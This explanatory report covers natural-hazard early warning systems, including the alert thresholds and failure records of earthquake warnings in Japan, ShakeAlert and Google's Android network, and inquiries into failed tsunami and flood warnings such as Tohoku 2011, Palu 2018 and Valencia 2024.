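These systems do not predict earthquakes. An alert goes out after the fault has begun to break, and it can arrive before the shaking because phone messages travel much faster than seismic waves. The software works in five steps:

1. Sensors detect the P waves, which travel at about 6.5 km a second and do little damage. The S waves, which cause most of the damage, travel at about half that speed.
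2. The software decides which detections belong to the same earthquake and estimates its location and magnitude.
3. It predicts how strong the shaking will be at each place.
4. It compares each prediction with a fixed threshold.
5. It alerts phones wherever the prediction passes the threshold, then repeats the steps as more data arrive.

Magnitude describes the size of the whole earthquake, while intensity describes the shaking at one place. Google's network uses the modified Mercalli intensity scale, on which 3 is weak shaking and 5 is moderate. If the estimated magnitude is at least 4.5, Google sends a "Be Aware" notification to places where it expects intensity 3 or 4. Where it expects 5 or more, it sends a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen, makes a loud noise and overrides the do-not-disturb setting. By June 2026 Google had added an alert level between these two.

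Japan has its own intensity scale from 0 to 7, with 5 and 6 each divided into lower and upper. It issues a public warning when its software predicts an intensity of at least 5-lower somewhere, and the warning covers every region with a predicted intensity of at least 4. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, which reaches people through government phone alerts and apps. One of the apps, MyShake, had a magnitude threshold of 4.5 in 2020 (Strauss, Kong and colleagues, 2020, *MyShake Citizen Seismologists Help Launch Dual-Use Seismic Network in California*).

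All these thresholds are deterministic rules, like the tsunami matrix. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) found that such rules would often fail even if the software knew an earthquake's exact magnitude and location. Shaking varies so much from place to place that correct alerts would not be the most common outcome, and missed alerts would outnumber false ones.

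If the software predicts shaking at half the damaging level for a suburb, the suburb gets no alert. With a lognormal spread of 0.7, it still has about a 16 per cent chance of damaging shaking. The area just outside the predicted danger zone is often larger than the zone itself, so these modest chances can add up to many missed alerts.

### What a higher threshold costs

The magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, on 23 April 2025 shows how the magnitude threshold for an alert affects warning time. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Google, lists the Android network's magnitude estimates second by second. The network detected the earthquake 5.3 seconds after it began and sent the first alert less than half a second later, with an estimated magnitude of 4.8. The estimate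 reached 5.0 after about 9 seconds, 5.8 after 12.7 and 6.0 after 17.1.

The earthquake was 10 km deep, so S waves travelling at 3.5 km a second would reach an imaginary town 60 km from the epicentre after about 17.4 seconds. The table is based on the assumption that everyone in the region gets an alert as soon as the estimate passes the threshold.

| Magnitude threshold | Estimate passes it after | Warning for the town | Earthquakes that reach it, for each one of 6.0 or more |
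|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 5.7 seconds | 12 seconds | 32 |
| 5.0 | about 9 seconds | 8 seconds | 10 |
| 5.5 | 12.7 seconds at most | 5 seconds | 3 |
| 6.0 | 17.1 seconds at most | under 1 second | 1 |

The last column uses the tenfold rise in earthquake frequency for each one-unit drop in magnitude. Raising the threshold from 4.5 to 6.0 would prevent about 97 per cent of alerts, most of them for earthquakes that do little harm. It would also prevent false alarms for small earthquakes whose magnitude the software slightly overestimates. But the town would lose almost all its warning of the large earthquake, because the software cannot predict its final magnitude in the first seconds.

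Better estimates ease this trade-off. In the post *Android Earthquake Alerts*, Google engineer Stogaitis (2025) reports that the median error in the network's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years.

Raising the alert threshold does little to prevent false alerts caused by faulty data. Such data has led warning software to estimate magnitudes of 5.9, 7.8 and 9.1 for earthquakes that were tiny or did not exist. Waiting until more sensors detect the earthquake gives better protection but shortens the warning time.

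### Japan's record since 2007

The Japan Meteorological Agency, which operates Japan's alerts, publishes the most complete figures. Its *令和５年４月から令和６年３月までに発表した緊急地震速報の検証* (2024) counts a public warning as false if the shaking stayed below intensity 4 everywhere, and an earthquake as missed if the shaking reached 5-lower without a warning. The agency's yearly figures, added up for two periods, show that the results improved.

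| | October 2007 to March 2017 | April 2017 to March 2024 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings | 183 | 115 | 298 |
| False warnings | 53 (29%) | 7 (6%) | 60 (20%) |
| Earthquakes of 5-lower or more | 170 | 87 | 257 |
| Missed earthquakes | 73 (43%) | 19 (22%) | 92 (36%) |

The agency's definition of a false warning is lenient. The software issues a warning only if it predicts shaking of at least intensity 5-lower, but the warning counts as correct if the shaking reaches only 4. In about 45 per cent of cases, the shaking never reached 5-lower. The definition is partly justified because each warning also covers regions where the agency expects only a 4.

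Alert systems will almost inevitably miss some earthquakes. On 6 January 2024, an earthquake of only magnitude 4.3 off the Noto peninsula produced shaking of 6-lower on the Japanese intensity scale at a single station, where the software had forecast at most a 4.

The record on missed earthquakes was worse in 2025. The agency issued 13 warnings that year, only one of them false by its definition, but missed 8 of 15 strong earthquakes, according to its *令和７年（2025年）の緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2025). Seven of the eight were near the Tokara Islands, a chain of small islands in the south-west. Warnings for earthquakes there came 16 to 22 seconds after detection, compared with as little as 4 seconds elsewhere, probably because small, scattered islands leave few places for seismometers.

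### Why Japan's software gave false alerts

After the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, aftershocks came so fast that the software often treated several as one large earthquake. *How to improve earthquake early warning for multiple simultaneous earthquakes* reports more than 40 false alarms in two months. In April 2016, the software made the same error with two small earthquakes in southern Japan, treating them as one of magnitude 6.9 and predicting intensity 7, the highest on the scale.

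In December 2016 the agency introduced a new method, the integrated particle filter (IPF), which uses both the arrival times and the strength of the signals to judge whether they come from the same earthquake. The agency's *緊急地震速報の技術的な改善等について* (2017) reports that IPF avoided the false warning when the agency ran it on the April 2016 data. This was not an independent test, because that false warning was one of the errors that had prompted the change.

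Another error, on 1 August 2016, had a different cause. Noise from one station at Futtsu led the software to predict intensity 7 around Tokyo Bay. The agency said in its notice that day, *平成28年8月1日17時09分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016), that this was a "forecast", a lower level of message than a public warning, and that it had cancelled the forecast after 15 seconds. A public warning requires two stations to detect shaking, so no warning went out. Forecasts need only one station because factories use them to stop machinery quickly.

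Private companies still passed the forecast on to the public through phone apps, and it disrupted some trains. *緊急地震速報（予報）の利活用の進展と課題*, the agency's later review, gives the estimated magnitude as 9.1. More than 40 per cent of people in the Tokyo area already received forecasts by some route, so a message meant for specialists had become a public warning without the detection at a second station that a public warning requires.

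The agency traced the noise to a faulty power supply. It then wrote two more rules, which discard physically impossible signals and cap the estimated magnitude (*緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について*, 2016). Until the rules were ready, it stopped using all 15 stations with the same type of power supply. Leaving out these stations could delay the detection of a nearby shallow earthquake by up to about 4 seconds, according to *平成28年8月1日に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）の原因等について* (2016).

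IPF did not stop the system from confusing separate earthquakes. On 5 January 2018, a magnitude 4.4 earthquake off Ibaraki, north-east of Tokyo, and a magnitude 3.9 earthquake in Toyama, on the other side of the country, happened at almost the same time. The agency's *平成30年1月5日11時02分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2018) reports that the software placed the earthquake off Ibaraki but calculated its magnitude partly from the Toyama shaking. The system sent a public warning to the Tokyo region and Fukushima, where the strongest shaking was 3 on the Japanese intensity scale.

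The agency then reviewed how the software tells earthquakes apart. In March 2018 it also introduced a second method, PLUM, which ignores magnitude and predicts the shaking at each place from what nearby instruments are already recording. PLUM was mainly meant to correct underestimates in very large earthquakes. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2019) later found that PLUM reduced underestimates and led to earlier warnings in six earthquakes, but caused more overestimates near the source.

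On 30 July 2020 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near the remote island of Torishima, and the software located it much too close to the mainland. It then used readings from a station more than 800 km from that wrong location, which raised the estimated magnitude to 7.3. Tokyo and 14 other prefectures got a warning, but no station recorded even intensity 1. *緊急地震速報の緊急的な改善策の実施について* (2020) describes the agency's remedy, another fixed rule that excludes stations more than 700 km from the estimated source.

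The end of the Tohoku aftershocks accounts for part of the overall improvement, since only 4 of 51 warnings were false in the four years to March 2017, a period almost entirely before IPF. IPF's share is therefore hard to determine. The better evidence for its effect comes from the year to March 2024, which included the large Noto earthquake and its many aftershocks. Only 1 of 39 warnings was false, compared with 23 of 60 in the year after Tohoku.

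Treating separate earthquakes as one event can occasionally help. On 1 January 2024, a magnitude 5.9 earthquake struck Noto 13 seconds before the magnitude 7.6 main earthquake. The software treated them as a single event, and the first warning went out 6.5 seconds before the main earthquake began.

### ShakeAlert's Nevada earthquake

At 8:06 am on 4 December 2025, phones in Nevada and California showed an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, although no earthquake had happened. Some of the phones were in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 320 km from Carson City.

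USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The software interpreted bad data from five seismometers as one earthquake. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres had caused false readings from three of them. The fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise.

ShakeAlert requires data from at least four sensors, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). This requirement is strong protection if sensors fail independently. If each had a one in a thousand chance of a false reading at a given moment, four particular sensors would all be wrong together once in a trillion moments. But a single communications fault affected three sensors at once, so the rule counted it as three separate detections.

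Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that this was the first alert the system had sent when there was no earthquake. Earlier errors had alerted too many people to real earthquakes. KION (2025) reported that USGS cancelled the alert several minutes later. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) asked USGS about the error and its criteria for sending alerts. USGS is changing how the software recognises false signals, but is keeping the requirement for very fast alerts.

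### Google's network of phones

Google's system uses the motion sensor that rotates a phone's screen when the owner tilts it. A phone that is charging and lying still can detect an earthquake's first waves. It then sends its readings and approximate location to Google's servers, which check whether the readings from many phones match the pattern of an earthquake.

In the Marmara earthquake, 560 Android phones within 30 km of the epicentre detected shaking, in an area with only two national seismic stations. The Android alert network also covers many countries that have no official system. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports alerts for about 60 earthquakes a month in 98 countries. According to *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025), three of about 1,300 alerted events were false.

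Another system's mass alert had set off one of those three. Alerts may also make the network less sensitive. Two minutes after the Marmara earthquake, Google estimated an aftershock at magnitude 4.1 and sent no alert, while other agencies put it between 4.7 and 5.9. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people were handling their phones after the first alert, so fewer phones lay still enough to detect the aftershock. Waves left over from the main earthquake also made the aftershock harder to measure.

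Google's score for the main Marmara earthquake counts shaking from intensity 3, which is harmless. By this measure, about 90 per cent of people in the shaken area lived where a timely alert was available, with a median warning of 56 seconds, and only about 1 per cent of the population in the study area got an unnecessary alert. But about 8 million people experienced intensity 5 or more, and the "Take Action" alert covered only about 1 per cent of them and came 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking had arrived. Most had already received a "Be Aware" notification, which would have woken few people at night.

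Mousavi and colleagues attribute the missing "Take Action" alerts to the magnitude estimate, which stopped at about 6.0 instead of 6.2, but such a small error can hardly be the whole explanation. Soft ground also strengthened the shaking in some places, and the software sent these alerts only where its best estimate of intensity passed 5. A rule that alerted everyone with, say, a 10 per cent chance of intensity 5 would have reached further inland.

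### Turkey in 2023 and the later reanalysis

The network's worst known failure came on 6 February 2023, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 struck southern Turkey and killed more than 55,000 people. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports, using Google's figures, that the software put the first earthquake's magnitude at 4.5 seven seconds after it began and never raised the estimate above 4.9. Half a million phones received "Be Aware" alerts. According to bne IntelliNews' *Google early warning app in 2023 failed to notify 10mn* (2025), only 469 "Take Action" alerts went out, though ten million people could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning.

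Google's phone network estimated a magnitude of 4.9 for an earthquake of 7.8. A large fault can take a minute or more to break, and the earthquake's final magnitude is hard to estimate until the fault stops breaking, but this cannot fully explain the error. Android Authority reported that Google's researchers, in their article in *Science*, blamed "limitations to the detection algorithms". *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* found that Earthquake Network, a smaller rival phone network, gave some users up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking in the same earthquake.

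Google re-simulated the earthquake and changed its algorithm, according to Eastern Eye. Running the new algorithm on the earthquake that prompted the changes is a weak test, for the same reason as with IPF, and its performance in later earthquakes is better evidence.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Google's estimate | "Take Action" alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, February 2023, first | 7.8 | 4.9 at most | 469 |
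| Turkey, February 2023, second | 7.5 | 6.3 | – |
| Marmara, April 2025 | 6.2 | 6.1 at most | Covered about 1% of those with intensity 5 or more |
| Venezuela, June 2026 | 7.2 and 7.5 | 6.2 in one alert | Nearly 1.4 million |

The two Venezuelan earthquakes came about 39 seconds apart, and Google says its software read them as one large event (The Next Web, *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes*, 2026). The magnitude estimate of 6.2 comes from users' screenshots described in The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026), and later estimates may have been higher. Even so, the software sent far more top-level alerts than in 2023.

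The alerts' effect on the death toll is unclear. The earthquakes killed at least 2,295 people, according to EMSC's *Mw 7.2 and Mw 7.5 VENEZUELA on June 24th 2026* (2026). Simon (2026), in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*, suggests that the alerts saved perhaps several hundred people but gives no count, and The Next Web considered it too soon to know.

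### Which parts are learned

The operators mostly describe rule-based systems. People chose the magnitude and intensity thresholds, the number of stations that must agree and the limit of 700 km. The formulas that turn early signals into a magnitude, and a magnitude into shaking, are partly learned in that seismologists fitted them to past earthquakes. In use, they produce a single estimate, like any fixed formula.

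Google presents its alerts as AI, but Matias and Brandt describe only "algorithms" that detect the first waves. Mostafa Mousavi, who helped develop the system, told Simon that it distinguishes earthquakes from thunder by the physics of the waves and the pattern of phones that respond. Stogaitis writes that the system is "constantly learning and improving". The improvements described in Google's *Science* article come from engineers, who analyse each event afterwards to find what went wrong and revise the software.

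Google's work in 2025 and 2026 improved magnitude estimates and corrected known faults, but it doesn't show how a trained detector performs in operation. Researchers have built such detectors. *On-Site Earthquake Early Warning Using Smartphones*, from 2020, describes a system that used one neural network to decide whether a phone's movement was an earthquake and another to predict the strongest shaking. Both updated every second for ten seconds. The developers designed the networks for the sensor in one phone model. The networks worked well on phones with similar or better sensors, but on a model with a noisier sensor they often classified other movements as earthquakes. A classifier adapted to that phone fixed the problem.

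This was a distribution shift, and a service that covers thousands of phone models would face many such shifts. A trained detector might have recognised the bad data from Futtsu or Nevada, since recordings of noise are plentiful. It would have had far fewer examples to learn from of earthquakes like the one in Turkey, which caused the most serious failure.

### What years of operation can show

Live operation exposes problems that few researchers would think to include in a hindcast, such as a broken power supply, a bad data link or millions of people picking up their phones at once. It also provides many cases, although the three systems count them differently.

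| System | Alerts | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2007 to March 2024 | 298 | 60 with shaking below intensity 4 | 92 of 257 strong earthquakes |
| ShakeAlert, 2019 to 2025 | More than 170 accurate | 1 with no earthquake; others too wide | No comparable count |
| Google's network, first three years | About 1,300 | 3 | No comparable count |

The total for ShakeAlert comes from a news video on Dailymotion, not from a published evaluation. Google's count covers the three years in its *Science* article. By July 2025 the network had sent alerts for more than 2,000 earthquakes, according to Stogaitis. Google's rate of false alerts is about 0.2 per cent and Japan's is 20 per cent, but the two rates are not directly comparable because Japan counts a real earthquake with weak shaking as a false warning. In Google's worldwide survey, 85 per cent of people who received an alert felt shaking,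 but only 36 per cent received it before the shaking began.

Most of the cases are also small or moderate earthquakes, while a few large ones cause most deaths. In Japan's largest test, the Tohoku earthquake, the warning arrived in time in every region it covered but underestimated the shaking around Tokyo, according to the agency's *緊急地震速報評価・改善検討会利活用検討作業部会（報告書）図表集* (2023). Large earthquakes near cities are too rare to show how well a system will perform, so Marcou, Lux and colleagues simulated alerts from recordings of the 2023 Turkish earthquakes for *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (2025).

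Operators also choose what to count and when to publish it. Google disclosed the Turkish failure more than two years after the earthquakes. "I'm really frustrated that it took so long," the researcher Elizabeth Reddy told the BBC, quoted in The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*. Stogaitis's post used three earthquakes as examples but did not include the 2023 disaster. Google's accounts of the Marmara earthquake also differ. Stogaitis puts the first alert at 8.0 seconds and the total at over 11 million, while Mousavi and colleagues give less than 6 seconds and over 16 million.

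Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of a single, highly successful event biases the results. Japan's agency is more open than Google. It publicly reports each missed earthquake and its cause, and in 2024 it corrected an old count of missed events from 21 to 20. An outside body with access to the raw data could apply one definition to all three systems.

### Why nobody approves the alert first

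The most obvious reason is time. In the imaginary town 60 km from the Marmara earthquake, a duty officer who took 10 seconds to check the data would cut the warning from 12 seconds to 2. ShakeAlert has staff on watch around the clock, but they check the data after the alert has gone out.

Protective action also takes little effort. If getting under a table is a hundredth as bad as the harm it would prevent, the cost-loss rule justifies an alert at a 1 per cent chance of that harm. By that standard, Japan could accept many more false warnings to reduce missed warnings. An alert does more harm when it stops trains or frightens people into running. At least 359 people in Istanbul were injured in the Marmara earthquake, mostly because of panic, though Mousavi and colleagues could not establish how the alerts affected this.

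A needless tsunami evacuation can last for hours, but a false earthquake alert is soon over because people notice within a minute or two that no shaking has come. Official corrections take longer. On 8 August 2013, noise from a sea-floor sensor caused Japan's software to estimate the magnitude of a 2.3 earthquake as 7.8. According to its *平成25年8月8日の過大予測事例への対応について* (2014), the agency reported four minutes later that there had been no shaking, but could not spread the news widely and took more than an hour to explain the error. Corrections cannot help people who should have received an alert but did not, as in Turkey.

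These reasons are weaker where earthquakes are rare. The Verge reported that at about two o'clock one morning, Google's network sent phones in the Brazilian state of São Paulo an alert for a magnitude 5.5 earthquake that had not happened. Google then shut down its alerts in Brazil, according to Android Central. In a country with so few damaging earthquakes, even a detector that seldom makes mistakes could send more false alerts than useful ones.

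## Investigations of warnings that failed

Yearly counts of false and missed alerts show how often a system fails but rarely why. Inquiries after disasters are much more detailed and have traced failures to wrong measurements, events the rules did not cover, officials who sent a warning late or ended it early, and the equipment used to send warnings.

### A magnitude that was far too low: Japan, 2011

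The earthquake off north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0, the largest ever measured in the country. About 20,000 people died or went missing, most of them in the tsunami. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) gives the timeline of its warnings.

| Time | Basis of the forecast | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:46 | Earthquake | – | – | – |
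| 14:49 | Magnitude of 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | Sharp rise at a GPS buoy 10 km offshore | Over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 15:30 | More buoys and tide gauges | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m |

Coastal gauges recorded waves of 8 to more than 9 metres before the water damaged them or cut their data links. At Ofunato in Iwate, marks left by the water showed heights of up to 16 metres.

The agency used a pattern-matching system. According to *First Results of the 2011 Off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (2011), its library held more than 100,000 simulated tsunamis, and the agency issued the first warning within about three minutes, as planned. The search worked correctly, but the earthquake magnitude it used was wrong.

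The agency calculates its quick magnitude from seismic waves that take up to about five seconds per cycle. The largest earthquakes differ from other large ones mainly in waves with much longer cycles, so the quick figure hardly rises above 8 however big the earthquake is. An earthquake of magnitude 9.0 releases about 45 times as much energy as one of 7.9. Staff accepted the 7.9 estimate partly because it matched the magnitude of 7 to 8 that researchers expected in that area.

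A slower method should have exposed the error after 15 minutes, but it failed because the shaking had driven most of Japan's broad-band seismometers off their scale. The agency needed about 50 minutes and data from around the world to calculate a magnitude of 8.8. Pressure gauges on the sea floor further out could also have helped, but the agency had no procedure for using their readings to update a warning.

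The agency concluded that the low forecasts may have led people to believe that the seawalls would hold. Its announcements of the first small waves, including one of 0.2 metres, may also have persuaded some people to stop evacuating. In *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*, Cyranoski quotes Akira Nagai, who headed the agency's tsunami observations division, as saying that the forecast "led to a slow evacuation". Many people never heard a forecast, so nobody can say how many deaths the 3-metre forecast caused. The South China Morning Post reported that power cuts silenced some of the broadcasts, and that the waves killed many of the volunteer firefighters who drove around telling residents to leave.

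### Words instead of metres

The agency introduced a new system on 7 March 2013. It still sends the first warning within about three minutes, but before doing so it checks whether the magnitude estimate could be too low. One check measures how far the strong shaking extends, which was about 700 km in the 2011 earthquake and 300 km in a magnitude 8.0 earthquake in 2003. Another calculates ground movement from instruments that the shaking does not overload. On the 2011 data, that method gives a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds.

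If a check suggests that the agency has underestimated an earthquake's size, it assumes the largest earthquake it considers possible in the area. It first describes the expected waves as "Huge" or "High", and may compare them to those of 2011, then gives heights in metres after about 15 minutes. The agency chose to start with a high estimate because a power failure may stop a corrected warning from reaching people.

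The agency also reduced its height classes from eight to five and now publishes the top of each class. This change alone would have done too little in 2011, because it would have raised Miyagi's forecast from 6 metres to 10 but Iwate's from 3 metres to 5 at most. The check on the magnitude is the more important part of the reform. During a serious warning, the agency also no longer publishes small observed heights and reports only that it is observing a tsunami.

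Under the reform, the agency takes uncertainty into account when choosing a warning but does not communicate it to the public. "Huge" means that the agency cannot yet tell how large the wave will be and has assumed the worst, but a person on the beach will read it as a confident forecast. Leaving this out is probably right when people have only minutes to act. Officials and later investigators would still benefit from a record of how likely the agency thought the worst case was.

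### The same error with more time: Kamchatka, 2025

In July 2025 the agency made a similar mistake, but no disaster followed. It first estimated the magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake at 8.0 and, 12 minutes after the earthquake, issued an advisory for waves of up to 1 metre. About an hour later it had raised its estimate to 8.7 and replaced the advisory with a warning of up to 3 metres along much of the Pacific coast. The source was well over 1,000 km away, so the first waves had not yet reached Japan.

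The highest wave recorded in Japan was less than half the published 3 metres, but it was still within the forecast because the "3 m" class covers 1 to 3 metres. Evacuees could not have known this from the headline figure. The caution also led to a death in Mie Prefecture, where a woman's car went off a cliff as she evacuated.

Distance accounts for most of the difference from 2011. Angove, Arcas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Ocean Observations Required to Minimize Uncertainty in Global Tsunami Forecasts* that centres forecast tsunamis well for coasts that the waves take more than three hours to reach, because deep-ocean gauges can measure the waves before they arrive. A local tsunami can arrive within 5 to 10 minutes, when a centre has only the earthquake's estimated location, magnitude and depth. In Severo-Kurilsk, a Russian island town a few hundred kilometres from the epicentre of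 the 2025 earthquake, waves flooded the port, but residents had already gone uphill.

### Events that the rules did not cover

The Japan Meteorological Agency acknowledged in its 2013 review that earthquake magnitude is a poor guide to tsunamis caused by seabed landslides. The same is true of tsunamis caused by volcanoes, such as the one that struck Indonesia on 22 December 2018. At about nine in the evening, the side of Anak Krakatau, a volcano in the strait between Java and Sumatra, slid into the sea. The waves reached the nearest coasts about half an hour later and killed more than 400 people.

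The Indonesian agency BMKG issued no warning. It put the tremor from the collapse at magnitude 3.4, and its threshold for a destructive tsunami was 7.0. People on the coast had felt no strong shaking, so they had no natural warning either. Officials first told the public that the water was an unusually high tide, and later apologised.

Scientists had published a simulation of such a collapse six years earlier, in which waves reached the coast in roughly the time they took in 2018. A scenario library could have included this scenario, but software that searches the library only after a large earthquake would never have retrieved it. Indonesia has since added sea-level sensors around the strait, so that an unusual rise in the water can trigger an alarm whatever its cause.

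Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai erupted on 15 January 2022 with a seismic signal of magnitude 5.8, below the 6.5 at which Pacific centres issue messages for an earthquake. In Tonga, many people fled inland when they heard the explosions, and the tsunami killed only a few people. Distant countries had more time but no established method for forecasting the waves. The blast sent a pressure wave through the air around the world, which pushed up the sea as it passed, so the first waves reached Japan more than two hours earlier than an ordinary tsunami would have.

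The Japan Meteorological Agency had said that evening that it expected only slight changes in sea level. Shortly after midnight, after a gauge on the island of Amami had shown a wave above 1 metre, the agency warned of a tsunami of up to 3 metres. In Peru, two women drowned on a beach where the authorities had issued no warning. After any very large eruption overseas, Japan now tells the public that a tsunami is possible, before it can forecast a height. The events of that night also led the Pacific centre to plan to reuse the 2022 wave records.

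### A warning that ended after half an hour: Palu, 2018

On 28 September 2018, three months before the Anak Krakatau collapse, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck near Palu, a city at the end of a long, narrow bay on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. Five minutes later, at 18:07, BMKG issued a tsunami warning for waves of 0.5 to 3 metres, which it ended at about 18:36. News reports soon blamed the early ending for deaths on the beach, where people had gathered for a festival.

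Later evidence made this explanation less likely. Video showed that the waves struck parts of the bay within minutes of the earthquake, and BMKG maintained that they all arrived while the warning was in force. The earthquake also cut power and phone lines, so many people never received the warning. More than 4,000 died in the earthquake, the tsunami and the landslides that followed when wet ground turned liquid. Because the fault had moved mostly sideways, researchers think underwater landslides in the bay made the waves much larger.

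The decision to end the warning was still poorly founded. The gauge in the bay was not sending data, and the nearest working gauge, about 200 km away at Mamuju, had recorded a rise of only 6 cm. This was weak evidence about the waves at Palu, because waves from landslides inside a bay fade quickly outside it.

Some invented figures show how weak. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance of a dangerous tsunami in the bay. If there was one, Mamuju had an 80 per cent chance of recording almost nothing, and if there was none, a 95 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a dangerous tsunami after the quiet reading is

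(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.27

The reading lowers the chance only from 30 to 27 per cent, which is still far above any sensible threshold for evacuation. A rule that ends a warning when the nearest available gauge is quiet treats a gauge 200 km away the same as one in the same bay.

Chile's navy had already cancelled a tsunami alert too early in February 2010. Its warning office ended the alert less than an hour and a half after the Maule earthquake, and larger waves then hit some towns. Angove and colleagues count 156 deaths from the earthquake and tsunami together, but do not separate those who died after the cancellation.

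### Data in the room, no alert on the phones: Valencia, 2024

On 29 October 2024, torrential rain flooded towns around Valencia in eastern Spain. It came from a *dana*, a pool of cold air high in the atmosphere that can stay over one area for hours. The official death toll was 232 as of September 2026 (ARA, *The judge of the dana raises to 232 the number of deaths*, 2026), and *Dos años de la DANA* (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026) put it at 233 a month later.

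The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, has focused on one message, the regional government's ES-Alert, a cell broadcast that comes with a loud alarm.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | The national weather agency, Aemet, issues a red warning, its highest level |
| 13:00 | Cars float down a street in Utiel, an inland town |
| 17:15 to 17:38 | An emergency official, Jorge Suárez, twice proposes a phone alert, by his own account |
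| 20:11 | The alert goes out |

Suárez's times come from his testimony, reported by ARA (2025). According to the judge, the emergency committee was discussing the alert at 17:20, nearly three hours before it went out, Diari Valencia reports in *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*. The system was working, and a technician took 2 minutes and 35 seconds to validate the message. The rest of the delay came from officials, who discussed whether to confine people to their homes and in which districts, consulted the government's lawyers by phone and translated the text into Valencian. Most of the victims were dead by the time the alert went out at 20:11.

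A technician testified that Salomé Pradas, then the regional interior minister, had ordered that nothing be sent until she approved it (ARA's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*). Pradas denies that her requests caused the delay. The same technician said that officials first considered an alert because they feared the Forata dam on the river Magro might fail. The dam held, but floodwater was killing people in Chiva, Paiporta and Catarroja.

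Officials also said they had lacked information. In July 2025 the judge found that Aemet and the river authority had supplied enough (ARA's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report*, 2025). Officials had received river flow data by email, and the data were also online. In a later ruling the judge called the complaint "absurd" (ARA's *The DANA judge accuses Pradas and Argüeso of "botched negligence"*). In October 2026 the judge added that the regional government should have had people watching the ravines constantly, from the day before if necessary (Crònica Camp de Túria's *La investigació judicial de la dana continua apuntant a la gestió*, 2026). This partly qualifies the earlier finding, because if staff had to watch the ravines, the instrument data may not have been enough.

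The wording was a separate failure. The alert told people to avoid travelling, but many were already at home on the ground floor. The judge considers staying put the wrong advice for ground floors and garages (Marco, *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*, 2026). A handwritten draft, which Pradas has since acknowledged as hers, did mention moving up to the first floor. The judge concluded in a ruling that a message to go upstairs could have saved lives in La Torre, a district of Valencia city, if it had arrived before 20:57 (elDiario.es, *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"*, 2026). On that finding, even an alert as late as 20:11 could have saved people there if it had told them to go upstairs.

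In Algemesí, Vicenta Aranda left her ground-floor home when the water reached her knees, and she was already upstairs with her daughter when the alarm sounded. She told Saiz and Fraddosio (2026), in *Cuando la alerta no llega*, that it only frightened them more.

### The Valencia case in court

None of these findings is a verdict, and the investigation of Pradas and her former deputy Emilio Argüeso will continue until at least April 2027. In February 2026 the judge also asked the regional High Court to indict Carlos Mazón, who was regional president at the time of the flood and spent hours at lunch with a journalist that day. The court refused in March. ARA's *The Valencian High Court rejects indicting Mazón* explains that by law the president takes on a specific duty to act only by declaring a catastrophic emergency, which Mazón never did.

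Mazón's defence denies that the late alert caused any deaths (ARA, *Carlos Mazón's role on 29-O*, 2026). The judge has declined to investigate the mayors of the flooded towns because they had no legal duty to protect the public in this emergency (Marco, *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*, 2026). Two of the mayors testified as witnesses on 2 December 2026. One said that an earlier alert would have saved lives, and the other said that the emergency call centre should have phoned the town halls (RTVE, *La alcaldesa de Benetússer asegura que "si el Es-Alert hubiera llegado antes"*, 2026).

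The regional government has since sent alerts earlier, though not every time. On 28 September 2025 it sent one at 15:28, shortly after Aemet's red warning and before the storm arrived (ARA's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment*). In September 2026 the alert came at 22:08, after streets had flooded and the airport had closed, according to Cerrada's *Valencia vuelve a inundarse* (2026). A month later, during storm Adam, the government sent six alerts and held four committee meetings, starting two days before the floods (El Plural's *La gestión de la DANA Adam subraya aun más las mentiras* (2026)). This uneven timing suggests that the decision still depends heavily on which officials are present and how recent the last scandal is.

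### When the sending system is at fault

On the afternoon of 9 January 2025, with several large fires burning, Los Angeles County staff prepared an evacuation warning for people near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge. The warning went to phones across the county, reaching almost ten million people. The text referred to "your area" without naming a place, so people 50 km from the fire could not tell that it was not for them. A correction followed about 20 minutes later, but some phones received the false warning again over the next day.

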